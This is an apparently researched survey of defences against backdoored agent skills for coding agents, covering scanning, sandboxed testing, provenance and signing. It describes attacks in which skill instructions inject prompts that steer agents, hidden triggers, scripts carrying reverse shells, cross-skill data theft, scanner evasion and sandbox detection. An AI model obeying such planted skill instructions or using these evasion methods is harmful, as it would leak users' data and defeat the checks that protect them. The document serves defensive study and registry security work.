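# Defending AI agents against backdoored skills: scanning, provenance, containment and composition-aware analysis

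## Agent skills and how they can be backdoored

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. It can run a program, read a file or send a web request, then use the result to choose its next action. Each of these actions is a tool call, and the ordered record of calls and results in one run is a trace. A general-purpose agent has no built-in instructions for how a particular company files its expenses or lays out its reports. A skill is a common way to supply them. It is a package of written instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that the agent loads when a task needs it. Several coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, accept the same kind of package. Anyone can write a skill, and people find and install skills written by others through public registries such as ClawHub and skills.sh.

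Installing a stranger's skill is much like installing a stranger's software, except that part of the package is text the agent treats as instructions. Some malicious skills do harm immediately. A backdoored skill is harder to catch. It works as advertised until a condition chosen by its author, the trigger, is met. It then does something harmful, usually as a side effect (a changed file, an outgoing message) that never appears in the agent's answer. The harmful logic may be spread across several files or calls. Security researchers disagree about where to defend against this. Some would scan every skill before installation, while others rely on knowing the publisher, restricting what a skill can reach, analysing the installed skills as a set, or monitoring whole runs.

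### What a skill contains

Agent Skills' *Specification*, which sets the common format, defines a skill as a folder with one required file, SKILL.md. The file starts with a short header containing the skill's name and a description of up to 1,024 characters, followed by instructions in any format. The folder may also hold scripts the agent can run, documents it can read, and assets such as templates or lookup tables. An optional header field, allowed-tools, lists tools the skill may use without further approval. The field is experimental, and according to the blog post *skills registry threat models* (2026), some agents enforce it, some treat it as advice, and some don't read it.

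Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *SkillTrojan*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), write a skill as

s = (m, A)

where m is the natural-language instructions and A = {a₁, a₂, …} is the set of scripts and other resources that the agent uses when it carries them out. An agent has a set of installed skills, S = {s₁, …, s_K}. The notation is handy because so many defences turn out to examine m alone, or A alone, or one s at a time.

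### From installation to execution

When a session starts, the program that runs the agent searches a few known folders for subfolders that contain a SKILL.md file. Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent* says these folders usually belong to either the user or the project the user has open. A project's skills travel with its files, so opening a repository from the internet can bring in skills that the user never chose. By convention, a project's skill replaces a user's skill of the same name. The guide suggests loading project skills only when the user has marked the project folder as trusted.

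The program then copies the name and description of every skill into text that the model sees from the start, usually the system prompt, which holds its standing instructions. Each skill takes up 50 to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the user asks what the March trip cost, the model compares the request with the descriptions. In most agents, the model decides whether the expense skill is relevant, though a user can also call a skill by name. If the model picks the skill, it reads all of SKILL.md into the conversation. The instructions may point to a script that adds up receipts. The model requests a tool call, the machine runs the script, and the model receives the result. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* explains that with Claude models, only the script's output enters the model's context, not its code.

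A skill's instructions tend to stay in the conversation once they are loaded. In long sessions, an agent has to drop or summarise older messages, and Agent Skills advises developers to exempt skill text from this pruning because losing it would make the agent worse at the task without any visible error. This is sensible for legitimate skills, but it also keeps a malicious instruction in force for the rest of the session.

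A skill normally runs with the user's own privileges because nothing separates it from the agent. When a user starts an agent on a laptop, the operating system gives it the user's rights, and the scripts it launches inherit them. Skills also share the agent's internal permissions. *Skills registry threat models* notes that if the user has approved shell commands, file edits and network access for a session, every installed skill gets all three. Convenience is another reason, since skills are meant to work on the user's files and a permission dialog at every step would make them much less useful.

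A skill's access depends on where it runs. Skills that developers use through Anthropic's programming interface run in a sandbox, an isolated container with no network access, whereas a skill in Claude Code has the same network access as any other program on the computer. A skill that is nearly harmless in the sandbox can therefore be dangerous in Claude Code. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Not Mention This to the User* that ordinary malware often has to exploit a flaw to gain the user's privileges, while a skill in the less restricted setting starts with them.

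### Three carriers of harm

An attacker can put harmful material in a skill's instructions, in its code, or in content that the agent fetches later. The model has a chance to detect harmful instructions but not harmful code, and a reviewer who reads the package before installation cannot see what the agent will fetch afterward.

Malicious instructions in a skill work because the model is supposed to follow the skill's instructions. Text that steers a model against its user's wishes is known as prompt injection, and in a skill an attacker doesn't need to disguise it as data, since the whole file consists of directions. Liu and colleagues found false urgency, coercive wording and demands for secrecy in the malicious skills they collected. Of the 632 vulnerabilities they labelled, 84.2% were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% in script files. Scripts still matter, though. The largest category, with 159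 cases, was downloading and running outside code, and since only 100 vulnerabilities of any kind were outside SKILL.md, at least 59 of those downloads must have started from a line in the instructions. Most agents also send a skill's description to the model with every request, so a skill that somebody installed once and forgot still contributes text that a stranger wrote.

Code is different because the model runs it without reading it. One skill in the same collection was presented as a calculator but contained a reverse shell, a connection that gives an outsider control of the machine. Even a model with excellent judgement would have noticed nothing wrong, because it would have asked for a sum and received one. *skills registry threat models* describes agents that evaluate a shell snippet in the skill file before the model is even involved. A skill can also declare dependencies on ordinary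 software packages, and installing those may run further code that isn't in the skill's folder.

Content that a skill fetches when it runs isn't part of the skill at the time of review. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, documented a skill that posed as an adviser on overseas financial products. Each time an agent used the skill, it first downloaded a product list from the publisher's site, with instructions to recommend the products through the publisher's referral links. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time without editing the skill. A technical report from the security company Snyk (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026) found remote dependencies that could control an agent in 2.9% of the skills on ClawHub and in 21% of the skills it confirmed as malicious. The attacker may also be someone other than the skill's author. In the same study, 17.7%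 of ClawHub skills fetched third-party material such as web pages or forum posts, and anyone who can write on such a page can try to plant instructions there.

Every malicious skill that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed contained malicious code patterns, and 91% also used prompt injection. Their explanation is that the injected text prepares the agent to accept code that a person would have rejected.

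### Harm in pieces

An agent with the expense skill might also have a message skill, from a different publisher, that sends text to a colleague or a chat channel. In access-control terms, the expense skill has the capability to read files, and the message skill has the capability to send data over the network. Each is harmless alone because leaking private data requires both capabilities. With both installed, the agent can read a bank account number off a receipt and post it to an outsider.

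Using several skills or calls together in this way, so that one can work on another's output, is called composition, and it is also why people install skills. A legitimate request such as "Send Dana the March total" needs the same two calls in the same order as the leak. The request differs from the theft in which data moved, to whom, and on whose instructions. The theft also doesn't require a dishonest publisher. A sentence planted in a receipt might be enough to redirect the message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn of this pattern, in which an attacker uses outside content to steer an agent into sending sensitive data through a public channel.

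Researchers use "composition" for several situations that call for different defences. In one, harmful logic is spread over several calls of a single skill. The expense skill might run ten times in a session, with each call routine on its own and the harm arising only from all ten together. A reviewer of the package has all the pieces but must work out what they do together at runtime, and a monitor that checks one call at a time is unlikely to flag any of them.

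A backdoor's logic can also be spread over several files in one package. *skills registry threat models* describes a package whose dependency list is unremarkable but whose prose gives one of those dependencies a harmful use. A tool that checks only the list passes the package, and so does a classifier that reads only the prose. A reviewer who reads m and A together has all of the logic available to inspect.

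When the logic is spread over several packages, reading any one of them can't reveal the harm, because no single package contains it. The expense and message skills are the simplest case. Detecting the harm requires knowing which skills are installed together. That information is available on the user's machine, but generally not to a registry that examines each upload separately.

### How often malicious skills turn up

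Two counts from early 2026 are the most useful, and they differ by a factor of twelve.

In January 2026, three months after skills first appeared in Claude Code, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two community registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They searched the scripts for suspicious patterns and had a language model read the instructions, which left 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate in a monitored container baited with fake passwords and keys. Two researchers reviewed by hand the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. The registries removed all 157 after the team reported them.

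Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report scanning 3,984 skills, covering everything on ClawHub and the hundred most used skills on skills.sh. They flagged skills using fixed rules and language-model judges, then checked the flagged ones by hand. They confirmed that 76 skills, or 1.9% of the total, were malicious, all of them from ClawHub.

Most of the gap probably comes from where the two groups looked. The registries in the larger study mainly index code that was already in public repositories, much of which was never meant to attract anyone. ClawHub was the marketplace for a popular new agent, OpenClaw, and attackers were flooding it with malicious skills during the Snyk scan. The confirmed share also varied by registry within the larger study, and was more than twice as high on skillsmp.com as on skills.rest. The standards of proof differed too. Liu and colleagues counted a skill only if it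 misbehaved within 60 seconds of running, while the Snyk team could confirm one by reading it. Copies inflate both figures. The Snyk study counted a skill again when it reappeared under a new name or author, and a single actor was behind 54.1% of the 157 skills confirmed in the larger study.

Both figures are lower bounds. Liu and colleagues rechecked 413 skills, a tenth of the candidates they had not confirmed, and found that 1.9% were attacks that only became visible over more than one session. Scaled up, that is about 80 missed attacks, roughly half the number they had caught. Another 93.2% contained dormant triggers that hadn't fired during the one-minute test. A dormant trigger isn't proof of bad intent, and the researchers left these skills out of the malicious count, but a one-minute test is clearly a weak way to detect a skill that waits for a condition. The Snyk team ran out of time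 to review all 534 skills, 13.4% of the total, in which its detectors had found critical-level problems.

A later and wider search found a rate between these two. *MalSkills* (2026) reports that its detector flagged 620 skills in a collection of about 150,000, and that 400 of them, across seven registries, were confirmed malicious. That is a little under 0.3% of the collection. Much higher figures, such as the 26.1% of skills that an earlier scan marked as potentially risky, include careless skills as well as hostile ones. The percentage of listed skills that are malicious also doesn't directly give a user's chance of encountering one, which depends on what people install. The hundred popular skills from skills.sh produced no critical findings, although Beurer-Kellner and colleagues caution that attackers can inflate download counts.

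### ClawHavoc

In early February 2026, Koi Security disclosed a campaign of malicious skills on ClawHub, which it called ClawHavoc. The skills listed another piece of software as a prerequisite, but that software was malware, typically a credential stealer on Macs. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analyses 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, of which 607 (86.3%) used a fake prerequisite. In May, after ClawHub had added automated screening, Unit 42 found two new skills that followed the same template.

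Published counts of the campaign range from "over 300" to 1,184. The low figure is the best documented. According to Unit 42, Koi's original disclosure listed 341 skills. *SKILLLITE* (2026) quotes Cisco as counting over 800 in March, roughly 20% of the registry, and *SkillGate* (2026) cites researchers who reported 1,184 malicious packages, also roughly 20%. If both percentages are right, the registry held about 4,000 skills for the first count and about 5,900 for the second. The marketplace may have been growing fast while the attackers kept uploading, and Snyk's total of 3,984 in early February is close to the lower estimate. Differences in what people counted (copies, versions, skills already taken down) could also explain the spread. It seems safest to treat 341 as the first confirmed batch and 1,184 as a broad, second-hand count of packages, with the true number of distinct skills somewhere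 between.

These totals amount to a fifth of the registry, ten times the 1.9% that the Snyk team confirmed and much closer to the 13.4% that its detectors flagged. The 1.9% includes only the 76 cases that somebody had time to check.

### From crude malware to backdoors

ClawHavoc was crude because the fake prerequisite was visible in the instructions and the harm came at the start, without a trigger. Counts of such skills are a poor guide to how common backdoored ones are, since backdoored skills should be under-represented in any sample that depends on visible misbehaviour. There is some evidence of triggers in circulation. Liu and colleagues found undocumented behaviour in 115 of their 157 malicious skills, and conditional triggers made up 18.4% of that behaviour.

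The main evidence on backdoors that are also spread over several calls comes from the laboratory. *SkillTrojan* assumes an attacker who can only publish skills that look useful enough for people to install. The attacker replaces the package (m, A) with an altered one, (m̃, Ã), and chooses a trigger, a function Trig(q) that equals 1 for some user queries q and 0 for the rest. The skill must work as usual when Trig(q) = 0, and the attacker's program must run during the agent's normal work when Trig(q) = 1. The language model is benign and unmodified, the attacker has no access to the machine after installation, and nothing may carry over from one run to the next. Feng and colleagues measure accuracy on queries without the trigger and the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered runs in which the harmful action took place. They inserted the trigger into the test queries themselves,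 so the attack success rate measures how reliably harm follows a trigger, not how often an ordinary user would set one off.

Within that model, they showed that a skill can remain useful and still carry out a hidden action when triggered, though the success rate varied widely between language models. They also found that two guard models (language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe) passed nearly all the samples. They called for signed proof of a package's origin, sandboxing, permission limits on resources, inspection of code at rest and while running, and auditing of traces. They also asked for future guard models and monitors that consider composition, tool calls and side effects together.

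## The case for scanning each skill before installation

A scanner examines a skill before installation and returns a verdict. The best argument for scanning is that when a registry scans each upload, one check can protect everyone who installs that version, including people who would never open a SKILL.md file. Attackers also repeat themselves, as the shared template of the ClawHavoc skills showed. Once somebody reports the first copy, a registry can block the others automatically.

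Scanning also takes little time or money. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Scans with fixed rules took 0.05 to 25 seconds per skill. Scans with a language model took 20 seconds to four and a half minutes per skill and cost $0.0004 to $0.55. At those prices, using a model to scan all 85,130 skills the team collected from ClawHub once would cost between $34 and $47,000.

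Registries vary in how they scan skills. ClawHub runs NVIDIA's SkillSpector, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard and its own rule engine. It also sends skills to VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, and to a guard model, according to *The sorry state of skill distribution* by the security firm Trail of Bits. The registry skills.sh shows results from three outside companies (Gen, Socket and Snyk). Yang and colleagues found no scanner on skillsmp.com and skills.rest, where Liu and colleagues had collected their malicious skills. NVIDIA is stricter with its own catalogue, scanning, evaluating and signing each skill before publishing it. The catalogue held 365 skills when *SkillPrivus* (2026) examined it.

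### Signatures and pattern rules

The simplest check compares a skill's files with known malware. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so a matching hash identifies an exact copy. A signature is a distinctive fragment that also appears in close variants. Such checks rarely flag harmless skills. In *MalSkillBench*, VirusTotal wrongly flagged 4 of 4,000 harmless skills and detected 21.6% of 3,944 malicious ones. These checks are well worth running, but a newly written backdoored skill has no known fingerprint to match. ClawHub's VirusTotal check partly makes up for this with Code Insight, an analysis by a language model.

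Pattern rules look for suspicious types of content instead of known files. NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* has 64 patterns in 16 categories, including hidden instructions, credential access and downloads of outside code. Each match adds points according to its severity, and the presence of executable scripts multiplies the total by 1.3. For a skill with scripts, then,

score = 1.3 × (50c + 25h + 10m + 5l)

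where c, h, m and l are the numbers of critical, high, medium and low findings. A score above 50 produces the recommendation "do not install".

A legitimate skill can easily reach that score. Suppose the expense skill has a script that reads a password for a currency service from the computer's settings (high, 25 points), contacts the service (medium, 10) and uses a software package without fixing its version (low, 5). That makes 40 points, or 52 after the multiplier. Yang and colleagues collected SkillSpector's published results for 84,560 ClawHub skills and found that 45.8% carried the "do not install" recommendation, far more than any estimate of the share that is malicious.

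### Following data through the code

A text rule can't distinguish a dangerous command from a comment that mentions one. Scanners solve this by parsing the code into a syntax tree, a structured outline that separates function calls from comments. Data-flow analysis then labels a value where it enters the program, say from a password file, and follows it from variable to variable until it reaches a network request or a command. The scanner does this form of information-flow tracking without running the code.

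Cisco's *Skill Scanner* combines several of these methods. Its three default analyzers match patterns against all files, check the integrity of compiled Python, and trace data through chains of shell commands. Users can switch on data-flow analysis for Python, a language-model review, a VirusTotal lookup for binary files, and a "meta" stage that filters out false alarms.

Data-flow analysis helps only a little. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared Cisco's default settings with a version that added it. On MalSkillBench, detection rose from 44.7% to 51.8%, but the false-positive rate (the share of harmless skills flagged) also rose, from 13.1% to 18.2%.

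A scanner can mistake an ordinary login for theft, because both can involve sending a password to a server. Yang and colleagues traced 36% of the false-positive findings they examined to access to credentials or local settings. Nearly half of those involved ordinary interactions with a service. One blocked skill, which makes phone calls for its user, had sent an access key back to the company that issued it.

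### Language models as judges

A scanner has to know what a skill is for to tell a login from a theft. A language model can read the description, instructions and scripts together and judge whether the behaviour fits the stated purpose. It can also assess attacks written in plain English, which code rules largely miss. On OASB, a benchmark of such attacks, Yang and colleagues found that Cisco's scanner detected 7.5% of malicious skills with rules alone and 96.8% with a model added. SkillSpector's detection rate rose from 11.8% to 64.5%.

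The table gives their results over all seven datasets. Ranges cover the models Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4. Subtracting a detection rate from 100% gives the evasion rate, the share of malicious skills that the scanner passes as safe.

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills blocked | Harmless skills blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's rule engine | Rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| skillscan-security | Rules | 85.1% | 50.4% |
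| Cisco | Rules and data flow | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| Cisco | The same plus a model | 88.1–95.1% | 16.6–17.8% |
| SkillSpector | Rules and data flow | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| SkillSpector | The same plus a model | 68.7–94.2% | 7.0–22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Agent | 79.8–87.5% | 7.3–13.6% |
| skill-vetter | Agent | 92.4–94.6% | 6.3–30.8% |

The way a hybrid scanner combines rules with a model strongly affects its false alarms. In Cisco's scanner, tested without its optional meta stage, the model can add findings or raise their severity but can't remove what the rules found, so it can only increase false alarms. SkillSpector has a model recheck all findings and discard those it can't confirm. With two of the three models, this reduced false alarms from 17.3% to 7.0% and 10.3%. With GPT-5.4, the extra findings outnumbered the discarded ones.

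AI-Infra-Guard and skill-vetter go further by having an agent inspect each skill. AI-Infra-Guard's agent explores the files, compares the code with what SKILL.md describes, and then reviews its own findings. The scanner skill-vetter is itself a skill that a coding agent follows to inspect another skill. It had the best overall result in the study with Qwen3.6, blocking 93.0% of malicious skills and 6.3% of harmless ones, but no registry used it.

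A judge can detect more malicious skills by reading a few suspicious passages than by reading everything. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a method that selects these passages using a model's attention (a measure of which words it draws on most) and gives only those to the judge. Of 131 confirmed malicious skills, this method detected 109, while a judge that read everything detected 81. Most of the additional skills it detected were disguised. The 131 are the skills that at least one of the two methods found, so these figures compare the methods and can't be used to estimate the share of all malware detected.

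These scanners' error rates vary from test to test. Cisco's model-assisted mode blocked about 17% of harmless skills in the study by Yang and colleagues and flagged 37% (1,465 of 4,000) in *MalSkillBench*, while Li and colleagues measured 54% on another benchmark. The samples differed, but the choice of model can matter even more. On one set of real skills, changing the model lowered AI-Infra-Guard's F1 score, which combines detection with the accuracy of its warnings, from 0.79 to 0.16.

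Reviewers don't always agree on which skills are malicious either. That set consisted of the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious. When Yang and colleagues reviewed them again, they judged 95 malicious and 34 benign, and excluded the other 28 as careless or unclear. They also found that removing exact duplicates from the 703 real malicious skills in MalSkillBench leaves 193. A high score on such a collection may partly come from detecting the same campaign many times.

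### Missed skills and the makers' replies

Many missed detections look fixable. Yang and colleagues sorted 1,243 cases in which a model-assisted scanner had passed a skill labelled malicious. In about three quarters, the scanner had detected the relevant behaviour but rated it too low to block, or classified it as harmless or out of scope. The team rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address these errors, and its average F1 improved in eight of nine test settings, by up to 22.7 percentage points.

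Attackers who adapt to the scanner are harder to stop. Trail of Bits got malicious skills past ClawHub's checks, Cisco's scanner and all three services on skills.sh, and needed less than an hour to devise and build three of its four test skills. In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) disguised 1,613 real malicious skills without removing their harmful function, and their most effective method evaded every scanner they tested more than 90% of the time. Since several scanners are public, an attacker can revise a skill in private until it passes and submit only the final version to the registry.

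Cisco and NVIDIA don't claim that a clean scan proves a skill is safe. Cisco describes its tool as "best-effort", warns that a skill with no findings may still be risky, and recommends human review for high-risk uses. NVIDIA says SkillSpector can't analyse compiled or encrypted code, text in images or behaviour at runtime, among other things. Its guide, *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation*, treats scanning partly as quality control for honest publishers. It recommends blocking a release until the publisher fixes or formally accepts any critical or high-severity findings, and changing either the description or the behaviour when the two don't match.

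Cisco also argues that scanners will improve. Its blog post *Your Agent Trusts Things You Never Approved* argues that the underlying model's reasoning limits what a scanner can detect, and that general-purpose models sometimes refuse to analyse attack code closely. Cisco is testing a two-stage design with OpenAI in which one security-tuned model reviews every skill and a second examines the difficult cases. It describes this as research and does not commit to releasing it. The post also recommends scanning when a registry accepts a skill, again before installation, and continuously afterwards, because a later update can make a clean skill malicious.

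Trail of Bits contributed a change to Cisco's scanner that rejects file types the scanner can't read and extends its code analysis to JavaScript and TypeScript. The firm still expects better scanners to help only "at the margins", and prefers vetted collections. This seems too dismissive for mass-produced malware, since even simple checks stop a useful share of it. The firm's scepticism is well supported for attackers who test a backdoored skill before uploading it. Ji and colleagues take a middle position, keeping static scanning as a lightweight first filter and following it with a test that runs the skill.

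### SkillDetonate: running the skill in a sandbox

Even a disguised skill must read a password and send it somewhere to steal it. Ji and colleagues built SkillDetonate to watch for such actions. It runs an ordinary coding agent in a sandbox, has the agent use the skill, and records system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. SkillDetonate's verdict does not depend on the agent's own assessment of the skill.

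A special file system controls what the skill can read. The skill's own files open normally. If the skill or the agent tries to open a sensitive file, such as a key that logs the user in to other machines, the file system returns a unique marker instead of the contents. For any other outside file, it reports that the file doesn't exist. No real secret is at risk, and if the marker appears later, it shows where the data came from.

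Some skills produce further instructions only when they run. SkillDetonate treats every file a skill creates in its own folder as part of the skill. When a new instruction file appears there, the system passes it to the agent in the same session, as though it had come with the original package. Ji and colleagues call this closure lift.

SkillDetonate then tracks marked data through a graph of files and programs, which it builds from the recorded system calls. If a program reads a marked file, everything that program later writes also counts as marked. This works even when the program compresses or encrypts the data, because the label follows the connections in the graph and doesn't depend on the bytes. A separate mechanism follows values inside a single program. The language model needs no special instrumentation, since it only receives the marker. If the marker appears in a message the model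 writes, it must have come from the sensitive file.

Two policies determine the verdict from these records. A skill violates the confidentiality policy if marked data reaches a network address outside an approved list. It violates the integrity policy if it writes outside approved folders, or installs or runs a program from an untrusted source. If the expense skill read a login key and sent it to an unknown server, it would violate the confidentiality policy even if SKILL.md described the transfer as a backup.

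SkillDetonate detected an average of 96.7% of the synthetic attacks, with a false-positive rate of 2.0%. The malicious set was 150 skills in their original form and two disguised forms. The harmless set had only 150 samples, also spread over the three forms, so 2.0% means three false alarms. Ji and colleagues report no false-positive rate for harmless skills from real registries, which tend to be more varied.

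SkillDetonate detected an average of 87.3% of real malicious skills across the three forms. On the undisguised originals, it detected 87.6%, while Cisco's scanner detected 98.6%. SkillDetonate did better only when the skills were disguised. Its rate stayed between 84% and 91%, while Cisco's fell to about 10%. The test covered the 622 of MalSkillBench's 703 real skills whose harmful effect the team could reproduce on Linux. If the 81 excluded skills counted as misses, SkillDetonate's detection rate on the originals would drop to about 78%.

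Ji and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. When they removed the tracking of marked data, the detection rate hardly changed, but false alarms rose from 2% to 16% because any contact with a sensitive file or a network looked like theft. Removing closure lift reduced detection of skills that unpack their instructions at runtime from 95.3% to 30.0%.

Most of the real skills that the test missed did nothing harmful while it ran. The agent read the malicious instruction and didn't carry it out, so there was no effect to record. Others needed a live server or an account that the sandbox lacked. A skill may also be written to try to detect a sandbox and withhold harmful actions until it runs outside one.

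A test takes about 153 seconds per skill, which is slower than Cisco's scanner (21 seconds) but fast enough for a check at the registry. Running all 85,130 ClawHub skills once would take about 151 days on one machine, or a day and a half on a hundred.

### SkillSentry: comparing runs with and without the skill

An agent may read a private file because a skill told it to, or because the user's task required it. Li and colleagues designed SkillSentry to separate the two causes by experiment. It first uses the skill's description to list what the advertised task needs, including files, operations and destinations. A skill can't lengthen this list just by requesting more permissions. A model then reads the package for behaviour that might go beyond the list, and turns each suspicion into a test plan stating the possible trigger, the expected action and the evidence that would confirm it. A second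 check discards plans that the package's contents don't support.

Each remaining plan leads to four runs with the same task and agent. Two take place in an ordinary environment and two in a copy containing one extra item, such as a fake password file, that the task doesn't need but the suspected behaviour does. In each environment the agent works once with the skill and once without it. If E(w, 1) is the set of effects in environment w with the skill, and E(w, 0) the set without it, the effects due to the skill are

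D(w) = E(w, 1) \ E(w, 0)

that is, everything in the first set that is missing from the second. Comparing D in the two environments shows whether the decoy set off anything new. SkillSentry reports a skill as unsafe only if an effect actually took place, came from the skill, and went beyond the advertised task. If a test never reached the suspected behaviour, the result is "unresolved", which is more honest than a pass.

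One skill in the tests claimed to delete temporary files only after the user agreed. In one run, skill-vetter accepted that claim. SkillSentry tested it by placing decoy files in the folder and withholding agreement. The files disappeared in the run with the skill but remained in the run without it.

On two benchmarks with both harmful and harmless skills, SkillSentry detected 96.1% and 94.7% of the harmful ones, with false-positive rates of 4.2% and 2.3%. Another scanner, skill-vetter, detected more on MalSkillBench (98.7%, with a false-positive rate of 3.9%) and was faster in a timing test on the other benchmark, taking about 22 seconds per skill compared with SkillSentry's 119. But across four types of disguise, SkillSentry detected between 76% and 100% of the disguised skills, while skill-vetter detected between 0% and 22%.

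### Triggers that tests never reach

A test can only detect a backdoor if the trigger occurs during the test. Suppose it occurs in a share p of the inputs from which a tester draws at random. One test misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.001 and the tester runs 500 tests, the skill has a 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, chance of passing them all. Getting the chance of a miss below 5% takes about 3,000 tests, or more than five days for a single skill at SkillDetonate's pace. The attacker chooses p, and a trigger ten times rarer requires about ten times as many tests. If the tester's inputs never contain the trigger, p is zero and no number of tests will find the backdoor.

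The backdoor is even easier to miss if the agent doesn't always carry out the harmful step when triggered. If it does so in only a share r of triggered runs, the probability of missing the backdoor becomes (1 − pr)ⁿ. With r at one half, the 61% in the example rises to 78%. The most common miss in the study by Ji and colleagues, where the agent read a malicious instruction and ignored it, is a case of low r.

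Reading the package before testing it can greatly improve the odds of detection. If the code reveals enough about the trigger for a tester to set it off in half of the tests, the chance that five tests all miss it is only about 3%. When Li and colleagues removed SkillSentry's source analysis and let it test without guidance, detection on the two mixed benchmarks fell to 8% and 4%. These rates are rough, since they fit samples of about 25 harmful skills each, which would mean two detections and one. But the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

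Guided testing therefore shares a weakness of static scanning, because a person or tool must find the condition in the package before building the right test. This is impossible when the condition arrives from a server after installation or depends on another installed skill.

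## The case for trusting skills by their origin

A skill's trigger may be impossible to find by reading or testing the skill. It is much easier to check the skill's provenance, which is verifiable evidence of who published it, what the package contains and whether anyone has changed it since. The main attraction of provenance is that users don't have to find harmful logic to be protected from it. The attacker in *SkillTrojan* can only publish a useful-looking skill and hope that people install it. If a company accepts only approved versions of skills from publishers it has chosen, that attacker must break into a trusted publisher's account or get a bad skill past a reviewer, both of which are harder than uploading a file to an open registry.

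Trail of Bits recommends trusting skills based on their origin because this approach already works for ordinary software. It advises knowing where each skill comes from, fixing its version, and controlling who can add or update skills. For agents that handle anything sensitive, it strongly discourages using ClawHub, skills.sh and similar marketplaces.

### Hashes, lockfiles and pinned versions

The hashes that scanners use to recognise known malware also let installers detect changes to a skill. With a hash function such as SHA-256, changing a single character produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second package with the same hash.

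Tank, a small skill installer, uses a lockfile that lists a project's skills with the source and expected hash of each. It computes the hash of each package it downloads and unpacks the files only if that hash matches the one in the lockfile. Another installer, agentskills-cli, hashes the path and contents of every file, so moving or renaming a file also changes the hash. A team that shares a lockfile can check that everyone has the same copy of a skill.

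Pinning fixes the version that the installer fetches. Users can pin a skill to a tag or a commit with gh skill, a command that GitHub (2026) launched as a preview in April. A tag is a label, such as v1.2.0, that a repository's owner can normally move to different content. A commit identifier is a hash, so it always refers to the same content. Publishers can also turn on immutable releases, which not even the repository's administrators can alter after publication. The update command skips pinned skills until the user chooses a new version.

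These checks stop an attack that a scanner could easily miss. When a GitHub user renames their account, the old name becomes available. An attacker can claim it, recreate the repository and receive every later request for the skill. The security feed CraftedSignal describes a study that found 121 skills pointing to seven repositories open to this takeover. The most popular skill had more than 2,000 downloads. A user who had pinned the original commit would get an error instead of the attacker's version, even if that version contained a backdoor no scanner could find.

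A hash recorded at first installation can't help if the skill was malicious from the start, and pinning then keeps the bad version in place. Pinning also blocks security fixes until somebody reviews and approves the update.

### What a signature proves

If attackers control the site that publishes both a skill and its hash, they can replace both. A signature prevents this by bringing in a secret that only the publisher should have. The publisher computes the hash of the skill folder and uses a private key to produce a signature from it. The user computes the hash of the downloaded folder and checks the signature with the matching public key. If F is the folder, H the hash function, pk the public key and σ the signature, the user accepts the skill when

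Verify(pk, H(F), σ) = true

This holds only if somebody with the private key signed exactly these files. A certificate connects the public key to a named publisher.

NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes how this works for the company's own catalogue. Each skill folder includes a signature file that covers everything else in the folder, including SKILL.md, the scripts and the reference documents. Strict verification fails if anyone adds a file after signing. A more lenient option ignores added files, and NVIDIA advises against using it in production without a documented reason. But the sample command in the company's announcement of the system includes the lenient option. A user who copied that command wouldn't learn that someone had added a script, which the agent might still find and run.

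The certificate is another weak point. Users following NVIDIA's guide download it from the same GitHub repository that holds the skills. Someone who took over the repository could replace the skills, the signatures and the certificate together. The check would then succeed for new users, though it would fail for anyone who already had the genuine certificate.

Suppose the publisher of the expense skill hides a backdoor in it that sends receipts to an outsider when a certain supplier's name appears, then hashes the folder and signs the hash. Every user who checks the signature gets a pass, because the folder hasn't changed since it was signed. The check would expose a backdoor that a download site added later, but not one that the publisher, or an intruder on the publisher's computer, added before signing. It also doesn't cover what the skill downloads when it runs. NVIDIA states that signing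 doesn't prove a skill safe, and tells publishers to sign the exact folder that passed scanning and review.

A signature is still useful after somebody discovers a backdoor in a skill. A registry can use it to find every skill signed with the same key and block them all at once. The signature also makes it hard for the publisher to deny responsibility. This deters a software company with customers, but not an attacker who can open a new account under an invented name.

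### Build attestations

Some skills contain compiled programs. A reviewer can read the source code, but the agent runs the compiled file. A build attestation shows that the file came from that source, which a signature alone doesn't show. An automated build service fetches the source at a particular commit, compiles it and hashes the result. It then signs a statement that connects the commit and the build process to that hash. A user checks the signature on the statement, compares the hash with that of the downloaded file, and confirms that reviewers approved that commit.

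GitHub publishes such attestations for its own command-line program, which includes gh skill, but they don't cover the skills that the program installs. SkillLedger, a small open-source tool, applies the method to skills. It packages a skill so that the same files always produce the same package, signs the package through Sigstore, and adds a build attestation. Sigstore is a public service that ties a signature to the publisher's online login instead of a long-lived private key. An attestation adds little to a signature for a skill made only of text and readable scripts, since there is nothing to compile.

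### Curated registries and named reviewers

Cryptography can identify a publisher, but someone still has to decide whether to trust that publisher. In a curated registry, reviewers make this decision once for many users. NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* sets out the steps that a skill must complete before the company publishes it as verified. The author gives the skill a narrow purpose and states its permissions. After the security scan, agents attempt a set of tasks with and without the skill, and a skill that doesn't improve their work isn't ready for release, even if it looks safe. The author also completes a skill card, a document giving the skill's purpose, licence, known risks and owner, who must be a person or an accountable team. The publisher signs the folder only after all these steps are complete.

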